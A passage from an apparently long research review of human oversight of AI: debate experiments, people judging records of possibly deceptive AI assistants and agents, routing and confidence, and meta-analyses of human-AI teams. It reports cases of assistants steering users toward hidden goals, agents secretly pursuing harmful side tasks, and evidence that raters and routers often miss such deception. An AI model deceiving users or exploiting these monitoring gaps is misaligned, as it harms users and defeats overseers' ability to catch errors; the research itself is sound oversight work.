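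| | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Professional writers | People, mostly student debaters | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge's access to the story | Up to five minutes, plus quotations | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Length | Two rounds | Until the judge stopped, 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds |
| Accuracy with debate | 72.2% | 84% | 88% |
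| Accuracy with one adviser | – | 74% | 78% |
| Accuracy without arguments | 74.8%, with the same access and quotations | – | 60%, with no quotations |

The single adviser, whom researchers call a consultant, argues for a randomly chosen answer, so it is right half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opponent.

### What changed between the experiments

In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the comparison group had the same quotations and five minutes with the story. Their result shows that arguments add little for someone who already has the evidence and can look for more. The later experiments tested arguments and evidence together, with judges who had no other way to learn about the story.

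Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, to act as debaters and judges. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could trust the wording. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The score was

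log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. Someone who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Giving the right answer 90% scores about −0.15 before the charge for extra rounds, and giving it 10% scores about −3.3, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Judges' scores averaged −0.89 with debate and −1.24 with a single human adviser. Judges with one adviser got 74% of the questions right, but they would have scored better on average by reporting 50% confidence and stopping immediately.

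The two methods also failed in different ways. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge failed to get the key evidence from an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. In debates, the most common problem, which contributed to 46% of mistakes, was that the honest debater did not use the evidence well. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. (Some mistakes had several causes.) Replies may therefore matter, which could be one reason the opposing displays tested by Jain and colleagues did not help fact-checkers.

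When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over a single adviser disappeared. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. With GPT-4 as the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. Their system drafted 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. It also checked quotations against the story. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate. Letting human judges interrupt the debate made little difference, according to *Lies, Damned Lies,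 and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of persuasion by language models.

### How far a hidden story resembles a discovery task

Hiding the story makes the judge somewhat like a person facing a discovery task, since the judge cannot work out the answer alone. But the judge lacks only information, and any careful reader can understand the right passage once a debater quotes it. By contrast, a patient who hears two AI systems argue about a cancer treatment may be unable to judge the evidence even with every document available, and there may be no document that contains the answer.

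The debaters in the story experiments also had everything they needed to find the right answer. In a real discovery task, both AI systems might be wrong about the same point, and neither would then challenge the error.

These results do not contradict the formal argument by Chen, Feng and colleagues, which assumes that the person can see the case. Here the judge cannot see the case and learns a little more of it from each quotation.

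### Debates about real facts

More recent experiments have replaced the hidden story with factual claims about which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds of either debate or advice from a single adviser, both using GPT-4o with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

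The average for the single adviser hides two large effects, which the published counts make it possible to separate:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

Judges whose adviser was wrong gave up many correct answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall in the correction rate, from 36.7% to 20.6%, on safety tasks with other kinds of help.

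The advantage of debate depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If people reacted the same way to an adviser who was right with probability *p*, their accuracy would be about 0.37 + 0.47*p*, which exceeds the 70% they achieved with debate once *p* is above about 0.7. In the fact-checking study by Si, Goyal and colleagues, ChatGPT was right more often than that, and its single verdict helped people more than arguments for both sides did.

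*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser. But a chatbot is not normally told to defend a wrong answer half the time, as the adviser is. Michael and colleagues deliberately chose this baseline as a worst case, an AI whose answers nobody can trust. The experiments support debate as a safeguard against such an AI more than as a way to get better answers from a mostly reliable one.

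The newest of these experiments used a much stronger debater. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. The 507 participants chose between two statements before and after either reading a debate or questioning a single adviser. About half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

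In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. In the single-adviser group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score was not significantly above 50%. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, too few to distinguish their final scores reliably.

Two other groups also read debates, before discussing them with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, which included about 324 people, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59% after the debate. This is better evidence that debate helped, though the gain is modest. Discussion afterwards added almost nothing. Combining several people's separate judgements worked better, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check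 them.

Without a hidden text, the debaters' advantage was their prior knowledge and skill at arguing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. Their AI judges already knew much of the relevant material, and the results of debate were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

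Those starting scores also show how far the people were from complementary performance. Before reading any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 93%. The people chose the false statement about four times in ten, even though one debater argued for the truth in every debate.

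## Judging whether an AI behaved safely

Developers often need to know whether an AI system deceived a user, did something dangerous or treated people unfairly. One way to find out is to have people read a record of what the system wrote and did, then judge its behavior.

Judging whether an AI behaved safely is usually a discovery task. A false statement by an assistant may be a lie or a mistake, and which one it is depends on instructions and information that the person reading it may never see. Some cases are closer to emulation, such as judging whether a household robot should refuse a plainly dangerous order.

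The records can also be very long. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, of 12 people each, with a web-browsing AI agent. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer.

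People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but their verdicts were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who used the old display.

In *RogueAI* (2026), a game in which players question AI agents to find the deceptive one, players picked the right agent in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Players who used all eight of their questions did no better. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in ways people do not expect.

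### Few errors that only people catch

Xu and colleagues tried to combine human and AI judgements on 1,886 questions. Most tested knowledge, reasoning or reading, but for 306 of them, people read a record of an AI assistant that might have been deceiving someone and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. About 420 online workers answered without seeing the model's answers, though they could search the web and use other AI tools to look things up.

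The researchers used 40% of the questions to set the routing rules and tested them on 952 others. They left out one set of questions that the AI had almost completely solved.

| Who was right | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the AI and the majority of people | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only the people | 85 | 8.9% |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% |

The AI alone scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. Choosing perfectly between their answers would have scored 77.8%, but the best routing rule reached only 69.3%. Its gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

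The rule sent people only nine of the 85 questions that they alone got right. The AI's confidence averaged 65% on those 85 questions and 52% on the questions that neither people nor the AI got right. So a rule that sends people the AI's least confident answers will mostly send them questions that they can't answer either. Even a cut-off chosen using the test questions themselves would have scored only 69.5%.

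The records of possible deception looked more promising, making up 19% of the test questions but a third of those that only people got right. People tended to notice manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and small departures from instructions.

However, a perfect chooser's score also includes lucky guesses. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, at least one of them will be right 75% of the time, but no rule for choosing between their answers could score above 50%. On one set of long records of agents doing office work, people were right 42.2% of the time and the AI 57.8%. A perfect chooser would have scored 79.7%, not much more than with two coins, so most of the apparent room for improvement may be impossible to use.

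The answer key for these records is also doubtful, because it counted a record as deceptive only if the agent had succeeded in its secret task. A person who correctly noticed a failed attempt would have been marked wrong.

### When two suggestions helped and when they distracted

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the AI split the question into subtasks and asked people for help with the ones it was unsure about. The table gives the accuracy of individual answers on 122 test questions.

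| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

With two suggestions, people did about as well as the AI alone, which scored 37.7%. The improvement was statistically significant only when the AI was right.

Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. If a reader has missed something in a long story, a suggestion can show them what to go back and look for. Some wrong suggestions also helped, because they were close to the right answer and easy to correct. In the deception records, a suggestion that an assistant was behaving suspiciously sometimes led people to look again and find real deception.

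Suggestions did harm on tedious questions, where people who might have worked through a long logical expression took the suggested answer instead. People also gave up their own good judgements about humour. In some sets of questions, they seemed to fix on the first suggestion and overlook the second, even when the second was right.

Dividing the question helped with facts that people could look up one at a time, but it failed on all 17 deception records in this test, where tossing a coin would have got eight or nine right. The AI had divided up the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. In one record, an assistant gave gardening advice while steering the user towards a hidden goal, and the AI produced ten subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

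### A larger test on safety judgements

Shi and colleagues, a group that includes many of the same researchers, then built a larger set of tasks related to AI safety. It has 3,957 items from eight datasets, and 416 online workers made 35,613 judgements about them. Each item received three judgements in each of three conditions: without help, with candidate answers, and with subtasks. The researchers used the most common of the three answers as the human answer.

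Some items were about whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an agent had secretly done something harmful, or whether a robot should carry out a task. Others were about which of two replies a user had preferred, or when it is right to treat groups of people differently. Nearly half tested facts or reasoning, which matter for checking an AI's work but do not involve judging its behaviour. Only 570 items were about deception, so the overall averages are weak evidence about deception in particular.

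People without help scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%, or 76.6% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet.

To leave this kind of room, the researchers excluded datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more, including two on which it scored about 96%. The results therefore apply to hard cases and don't show how often AI systems get safety judgements wrong in general. Both models are also less capable than the best ones of late 2026.

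Either model paired better with people than with the other model. On the test items, a perfect chooser between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9%, while one choosing between people's answers and either model's would have scored 78.1% to 79.1%. The models shared more errors with each other than with people. In one group of household tasks, for example, people refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

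### More agreement and fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help from the earlier study. For the first kind, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The candidates appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in each, so that people would not simply pick the one with the highest confidence.

In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks and answered each one several times. If its answers to a subtask mostly agreed, it filled in that answer, which the person could edit. The person answered the remaining subtasks. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review. It also had to explain how each subtask related to the original question, because it had previously produced a list of irrelevant questions about gardening.

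| | AI right | AI wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy changed by at most two points, but the correction rate fell by about two fifths with both methods. People became more accurate on cases the AI got right and less accurate on cases it got wrong.

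Their answers therefore became less useful for catching the AI's errors. People could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items without help, but on about 7% with candidate answers. The best possible score from combining their answers with Sonnet's fell from 78% to about 72%.

With subtasks, people scored 66.5% on the test items, slightly better than Gemini (64.9%) and people without help (64.6%), which counts as complementary performance. But Sonnet alone scored 67.0% on the same items.

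The effects also varied widely between tasks. Candidate answers and subtasks each raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about treating groups differently. But candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on one set of factual questions, where Sonnet had written them without a web search. On detailed plans for dangerous household tasks, people gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

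These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues recruited people for each condition in separate studies and their records do not show random assignment. On the household tasks, just 11 people made all the unassisted judgements, about 175 each, so a few unusually careful raters could account for the difference. Worse raters in the assisted groups would not easily explain the main result, though, because they should also have done worse where the AI was right.

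Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the study can't show which kind is better. And the researchers sometimes decided whether the AI was right using different answers from the ones people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people.

People do not always accept an AI's judgments about whether someone is lying. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the verdicts of an accurate lie-detection model scored 76%, while the model alone scored 90%. They would have scored higher if they had overruled it less. Designs that only try to make people more sceptical could make this problem worse.

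### Why raters missed the right answer

The candidate lists often contained the right answer even when Sonnet's top answer was wrong. But in those cases, people choosing from the list picked it only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Each question had only two possible answers, so choosing at random would have worked far better.

People could not see which candidate Sonnet favoured, but the wording of the reasons may have revealed it. In one case, Sonnet stated flatly that a message was truthful when arguing for the wrong answer, but began its argument for the right one with "one could argue". Two of three people chose the wrong answer, although all three people without help had got it right. Sonnet had misjudged the case and also wrote the argument for the right answer, whereas in the debate experiments a separate debater was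 trying to make the best case for the right answer.

Being less confident did not always prevent mistakes either. In another case, all three people with candidate answers chose the wrong one, and they were less confident on average than the three who correctly chose the other without help.

With subtasks, people often had little left to do. On the largest dataset, which tested cultural knowledge, Gemini had already answered 96% of subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it had answered all of them. Gemini left a subtask blank only if its answers varied across attempts, so it would fill in any wrong answer that it gave every time.

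The subtasks could also push people towards an answer. In one case, people had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. One of Gemini's subtasks asked which reply offered "more empathetic and detailed validation", and Gemini filled in the reply it favoured. Another subtask included the fact that the two replies shared most of their text, which might have counted against this choice, but the final answer didn't reflect it. All three people who saw the subtasks agreed with Gemini, while all three who worked without help correctly chose the other reply. People can feel they have checked carefully when they work through several questions, even if the AI has answered them all.

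### Routing that gained almost nothing

Shi and colleagues also tested several routing rules in each of 260 configurations, which differed in the dataset, the measure of confidence, the method of adjusting that measure, and the pairing of people and AI.

On average, routing scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even though the researchers picked the rule that did best on the test items in each configuration. This comparison is demanding because someone building a system may not know in advance whether people or the AI will be better at a given task.

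The results were slightly better when compared with a fixed choice of model. Across all test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people scored 68.0%, about one point above Sonnet alone. A perfect chooser would have scored 12 points above Sonnet. Routing helped most clearly on questions that people could answer by searching the web, where it raised the score from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%.

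Routing worked much worse for safety judgements. On deception and unsafe household tasks, three of the routing methods missed the same corrections, about 59% of those that people could have made. On the other five datasets, the share that all three missed was only 3% or 4%.

Giving people AI help on the routed cases did not solve the problem. The help made people better at agreeing with right answers, but this adds little because routing already keeps the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of items. People mainly improve the combined system by correcting the AI's errors, and they made fewer corrections with help. When the help was candidate answers, the combined system was 7.2 points less accurate on items that Sonnet got wrong than when people had no help. When the help was subtasks, it was 1.7 points less accurate, which could be due to chance.

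### Well-calibrated confidence that does not find errors

An AI's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Routing needs a different property, discrimination, which means that right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model can be well calibrated without having discrimination.

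Suppose two AI systems each judge 100 records and get 70 right. The first gives 70% confidence on every record. The second gives 90% confidence on 50 records and gets 45 of them right, and 50% confidence on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second system's confidence helps locate its errors, since 25 of the 30 are among the records it judged with 50% confidence.

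The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. Agreement among the three human raters predicted whether people were right with a score of 0.64.

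A model with a score in this range has to withhold many right answers to cut its errors substantially. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. A router would have to send all those questions, which the model had answered correctly, to people who might get them wrong.

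Researchers can improve calibration by rescaling a model's confidence values, for example by lowering them all if the model is overconfident. The standard methods keep the answers in essentially the same order of confidence, so the least confident tenth contains the same cases. Pooling tasks can also make rescaling look better than it is. Shi and colleagues found that rescaled confidence differed from accuracy by 4 to 9 points on average when they pooled all the tasks, but by 14 to 18 points within a single dataset. The pooled gap was smaller because overconfidence on one kind of task offset underconfidence on another.

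GPT-5-mini's confidence was almost useless on deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting it. The best had an AUROC of about 0.81 across all their questions, but every method scored close to 0.5, which is chance level, on the deception records.

One reason is that a model can make the same mistake every time. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, agreement between repeated runs was a good guide to whether an answer was right, but on many safety judgements the runs agree even when they are wrong. For 39 dangerous household tasks that people would have correctly refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the router kept that answer.

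Routing questions well also requires identifying where people would do better than the AI, which is not always where the AI is unsure. When Sonnet's five answers to a question were split, people won 33 of their disagreements with it and lost 17 on cultural knowledge, but won 11 and lost 17 on reasoning.

Shi and colleagues therefore tried routing by the content of the question. They gave a language model the patterns from the earlier study, such as people being good at noticing manipulation, and asked it to choose whether each question should go to a person or an AI. Across the eight datasets, this method scored about one point lower on average than the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. It did significantly better than the AI on one set of deception questions, though people alone did better still.

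They also trained routers on the internal workings of Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internals are open to researchers. These methods beat both the model and the people on some datasets, but none did so consistently.

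## What the pooled experiments show, and the effect of feedback

Experiments on human-AI teams are often small, and they differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can also compare types of experiment, such as those with and without explanations.

Some experiments measure accuracy and others measure errors or time, so researchers first convert the results to a common scale. A widely used one is Hedges' *g*:

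*g* = (team's average score − comparison average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and *g* includes a small correction for bias in small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a team that averages 5 points above the comparison has a *g* of 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value means the team did worse.

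### Better than people, worse than the better member

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

| Experiments | Effects | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with the better member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
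| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| With explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

A *g* of 0.64 means that the average person with AI help did better than about 74% of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. But human-AI teams did significantly worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

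On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the human-AI team beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, so complementary performance is not rare. The average is negative because the losses outweighed the gains.

Who was better alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. The definition of complementary performance may explain part of the result too. If the person is the better member, the team only has to beat the person, which is the same as augmentation, and AI help usually achieves that. If the AI is better, the person has to improve on it by overriding it, and most of those overrides have to be right. (The two figures for people who were better alone should be equal, since both compare the team with the person. They differ slightly because of the statistical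 model, and a separate analysis of these experiments gives 0.39 for both.)

Teams also did better when they created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose between answers. The average effect for creation was 0.19 compared with the better member working alone, though it came from only 34 effects and was not significantly different from zero.

The pooled figures have some weaknesses. The weights reflect how much participants' scores varied, but not how many cases they judged, which ranged from 15 images in one experiment to 500 in another. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals favour results in which AI help improves on people alone, so 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member.

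### What explanations add on average

In the 2024 analysis, teams did about equally well with and without explanations. This comparison is across experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks or AI systems.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) compared these conditions more directly in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, pooling 11 results from experiments in which some people saw only an AI's answers and others also saw explanations. The explanations added 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. In 33 results comparing people who had explained AI advice with people who had no AI, the gain was 0.59. Nearly all of that gain probably came from the AI's answers, so an experiment without an answer-only group can make a useless explanation look valuable.

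The analysis draws on only nine papers and counts a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation. The effects varied a lot. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that in a new experiment, explanations could plausibly change performance by anything from −0.59 to 0.74.

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and overlaps very little with the earlier set of studies. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from another company also agreed with 90% of the sampled screening decisions and 83% of the sampled final decisions on which papers to include.

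As of October 26, 2026, the update had 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Human-AI teams did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an effect size of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) across the 171 effects that allow this comparison. Those 171 effects come from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones reduces the gap to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

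Unlike the 2024 analysis, the update found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may also have had stronger AI systems or tasks that were easier to help with.

### Why a larger gain need not mean more errors caught

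Even if explanations caused the larger gains, people might not have become better at detecting errors. In the invented example from the start, a person got 70 of 100 cases right alone and 78 with an AI's answers, including 4 that the AI got wrong. If an explanation makes the person accept almost all of the AI's answers, they might get 80 cases right, 78 where the AI is right and 2 where it is wrong. Their gain over working alone would rise from 8 cases to 10, but the number of AI errors they correct would fall from 4 to 2.

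Two 2026 experiments measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

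*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* had a less favourable result. Its explanations made people rely more on the AI, but much of that extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

### How feedback could teach people where a model fails

In most of these experiments, people never found out which of the AI's answers were wrong. With outcome feedback, they do find out, so they have a chance to learn where the model makes mistakes.

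Suppose a reader is checking hotel reviews with a classifier that highlights "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The highlighting alone shows only that the classifier relies on this word. If the reader also gets feedback on which of the classifier's answers are wrong, they may notice that it often errs when a review of a New York hotel mentions Chicago. The explanation helps them see what the errors have in common. The formal argument by Chen, Feng and colleagues does not cover this combination of explanation and feedback, because the correct answers come from outside the model.

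However, the reader has to see enough errors. If an AI is right with probability *p*, and a share *s* of its errors are of one kind, then the number of cases a person needs to see to meet *k* errors of that kind is, on average,

*k* ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *s*)

If a quarter of an AI's errors are of one kind, a person has to go through about 200 cases to see five of them when the AI is right 90% of the time, and about 2,000 when it is right 99% of the time.

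Feedback can also raise people's accuracy simply by showing them that the AI is more accurate than they are, so they follow it more often. They may then correct fewer of its errors.

### Experiments that happened to give feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most did not give people a chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the papers gave outcome feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not.

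The table shows how teams did compared with the better member.

| Experiments | Effects | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Providing explanations without feedback was clearly associated with a performance loss. The estimate for explanations with feedback is positive, but its interval includes zero. The two estimates differ by 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

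This is a plausible reading, but the 24 effects come from very few sources. According to the researchers' list, only four of the ten papers with feedback also had explanations. One is the study of beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, who deliberately chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their human-AI teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, with or without explanations. This may be mostly because of the matched accuracy rather than the feedback.

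In another of the four papers, Alufaisan and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would reoffend. Schemmer and colleagues found their largest loss from adding explanations in this paper. So at least two of the four papers show little sign that explanations helped people who had feedback more than the AI's answers alone did.

Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such differences by repeating the analysis, adjusting for one other feature of the experiments at a time. The results pointed in the same direction in all 12 versions. But researchers who gave feedback may also have differed from the others in several ways at once, such as by paying for accuracy, choosing easier tasks and matching the AI to the people. Adjusting for one feature at a time can't separate the effects of these differences, and adjusting for many at once would take more than ten papers. The two teams also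 seem to have counted differently, since Berger and colleagues list 172 effects with explanations and the original analysis lists 142.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and could understate the benefit of feedback, because most papers average over all cases, including those that people judged before they had learned anything. In three datasets that recorded every answer, they found that people learned over time to agree with an AI that was better than they were, if they had informative signals. However, people can agree more with a better AI without learning where it fails.

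### A direct test of feedback

To measure the effect of feedback, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues did this in two experiments with 1,511 people in total (*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, 2024).

Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, including their ages and how they had rated each other. They estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date, first on their own for 12 couples and then for the same 12 with an AI's estimate. The first two couples were for practice. Some participants also saw a bar chart of the details that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Three of the six groups learned after each final estimate whether the couple had matched.

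The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If someone first answers 40%, sees the AI's answer of 80% and changes their own to 60%, the weight is 0.5. A final answer of 100% gives a weight of 1.5, which the researchers call overshooting, and a final answer of 30% gives −0.25, which they call contradicting the AI.

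Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It also made people's estimates more accurate, but by much less, and this improvement was significant only in the first experiment. Neither kind of chart improved accuracy, and the charts were no more useful to people who had feedback, although combining the two looked promising in the analysis by Berger and colleagues.

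Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that overshot the AI rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that contradicted it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to go against the AI on later couples after they had moved towards its estimate and then found that their first estimate was better.

That is a reasonable response if one error predicts the next, but here it probably did not. Whether two people want to meet again depends partly on chance, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 70% was a good estimate. Ten couples are also far too few to learn which kinds of couple the AI misjudges. Ahn and colleagues' result is good evidence that a few rounds of noisy feedback do not make explanations useful, but it does not show what people might learn from hundreds of cases with clear answers, such as whether a circuit board works.

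Practice can improve people's judgements even without an AI's help, as it seems to have done for the fact-checkers studied by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues. So experiments on longer training also need a group that practises without feedback.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

Developers who know where an AI does badly can tell its users, who then do not have to discover it from hundreds of cases. The tutorials on fake reviews, by contrast, taught people the signs of a fake but not where the classifier went wrong.

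Cabrera and colleagues tested such notes on the fake hotel reviews, the birds, and satellite photographs. In each task, the AI did badly on two groups of cases, and a note appeared whenever a case from either group came up. For the satellite photographs, the AI confused clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses.

The notes significantly improved accuracy on only one of the six weak kinds of case, the two similar woodpeckers, where they removed the loss that the AI's answers had caused. The experiment could easily have missed smaller benefits, because its groups were small and each person judged only five cases of each weak kind.

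The woodpecker results suggest that a note about the AI's errors is most useful when people can do the task themselves but have been relying on the AI. The group without AI could tell the two species apart by looking, but people with the AI had stopped doing so because they trusted it. A warning that the AI confused these species was enough to make them look again. People warned about a hotel review have no similar ability to judge it themselves. With the satellite photographs, people were already about 90% accurate without help, which left little room to improve.

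People may also need time to learn how to use the notes. In the fake-review task, those who saw the notes started out about as accurate as those who saw only the AI's answers, and later became more accurate. Their accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points per case over the 30 cases, and by about half as much in the bird task. Both trends were significant, though the researchers had not planned to test for them.

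Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, report a benefit when an operator has to keep control of a changing system with an AI's support. This task is closer to many industrial jobs than judging a series of unrelated reviews is.

Cabrera and colleagues say developers might warn users about a model's weakness instead of fixing it because a fix may need a lot of new training data and can introduce other faults. If a model is right on only one in five cases of some kind, developers can also hide its answers on those cases, though a warning leaves people free to use the answers. When Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues hid an AI's wrong scores from clinicians, this prevented some errors but not others.

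### Whether participants could have known better

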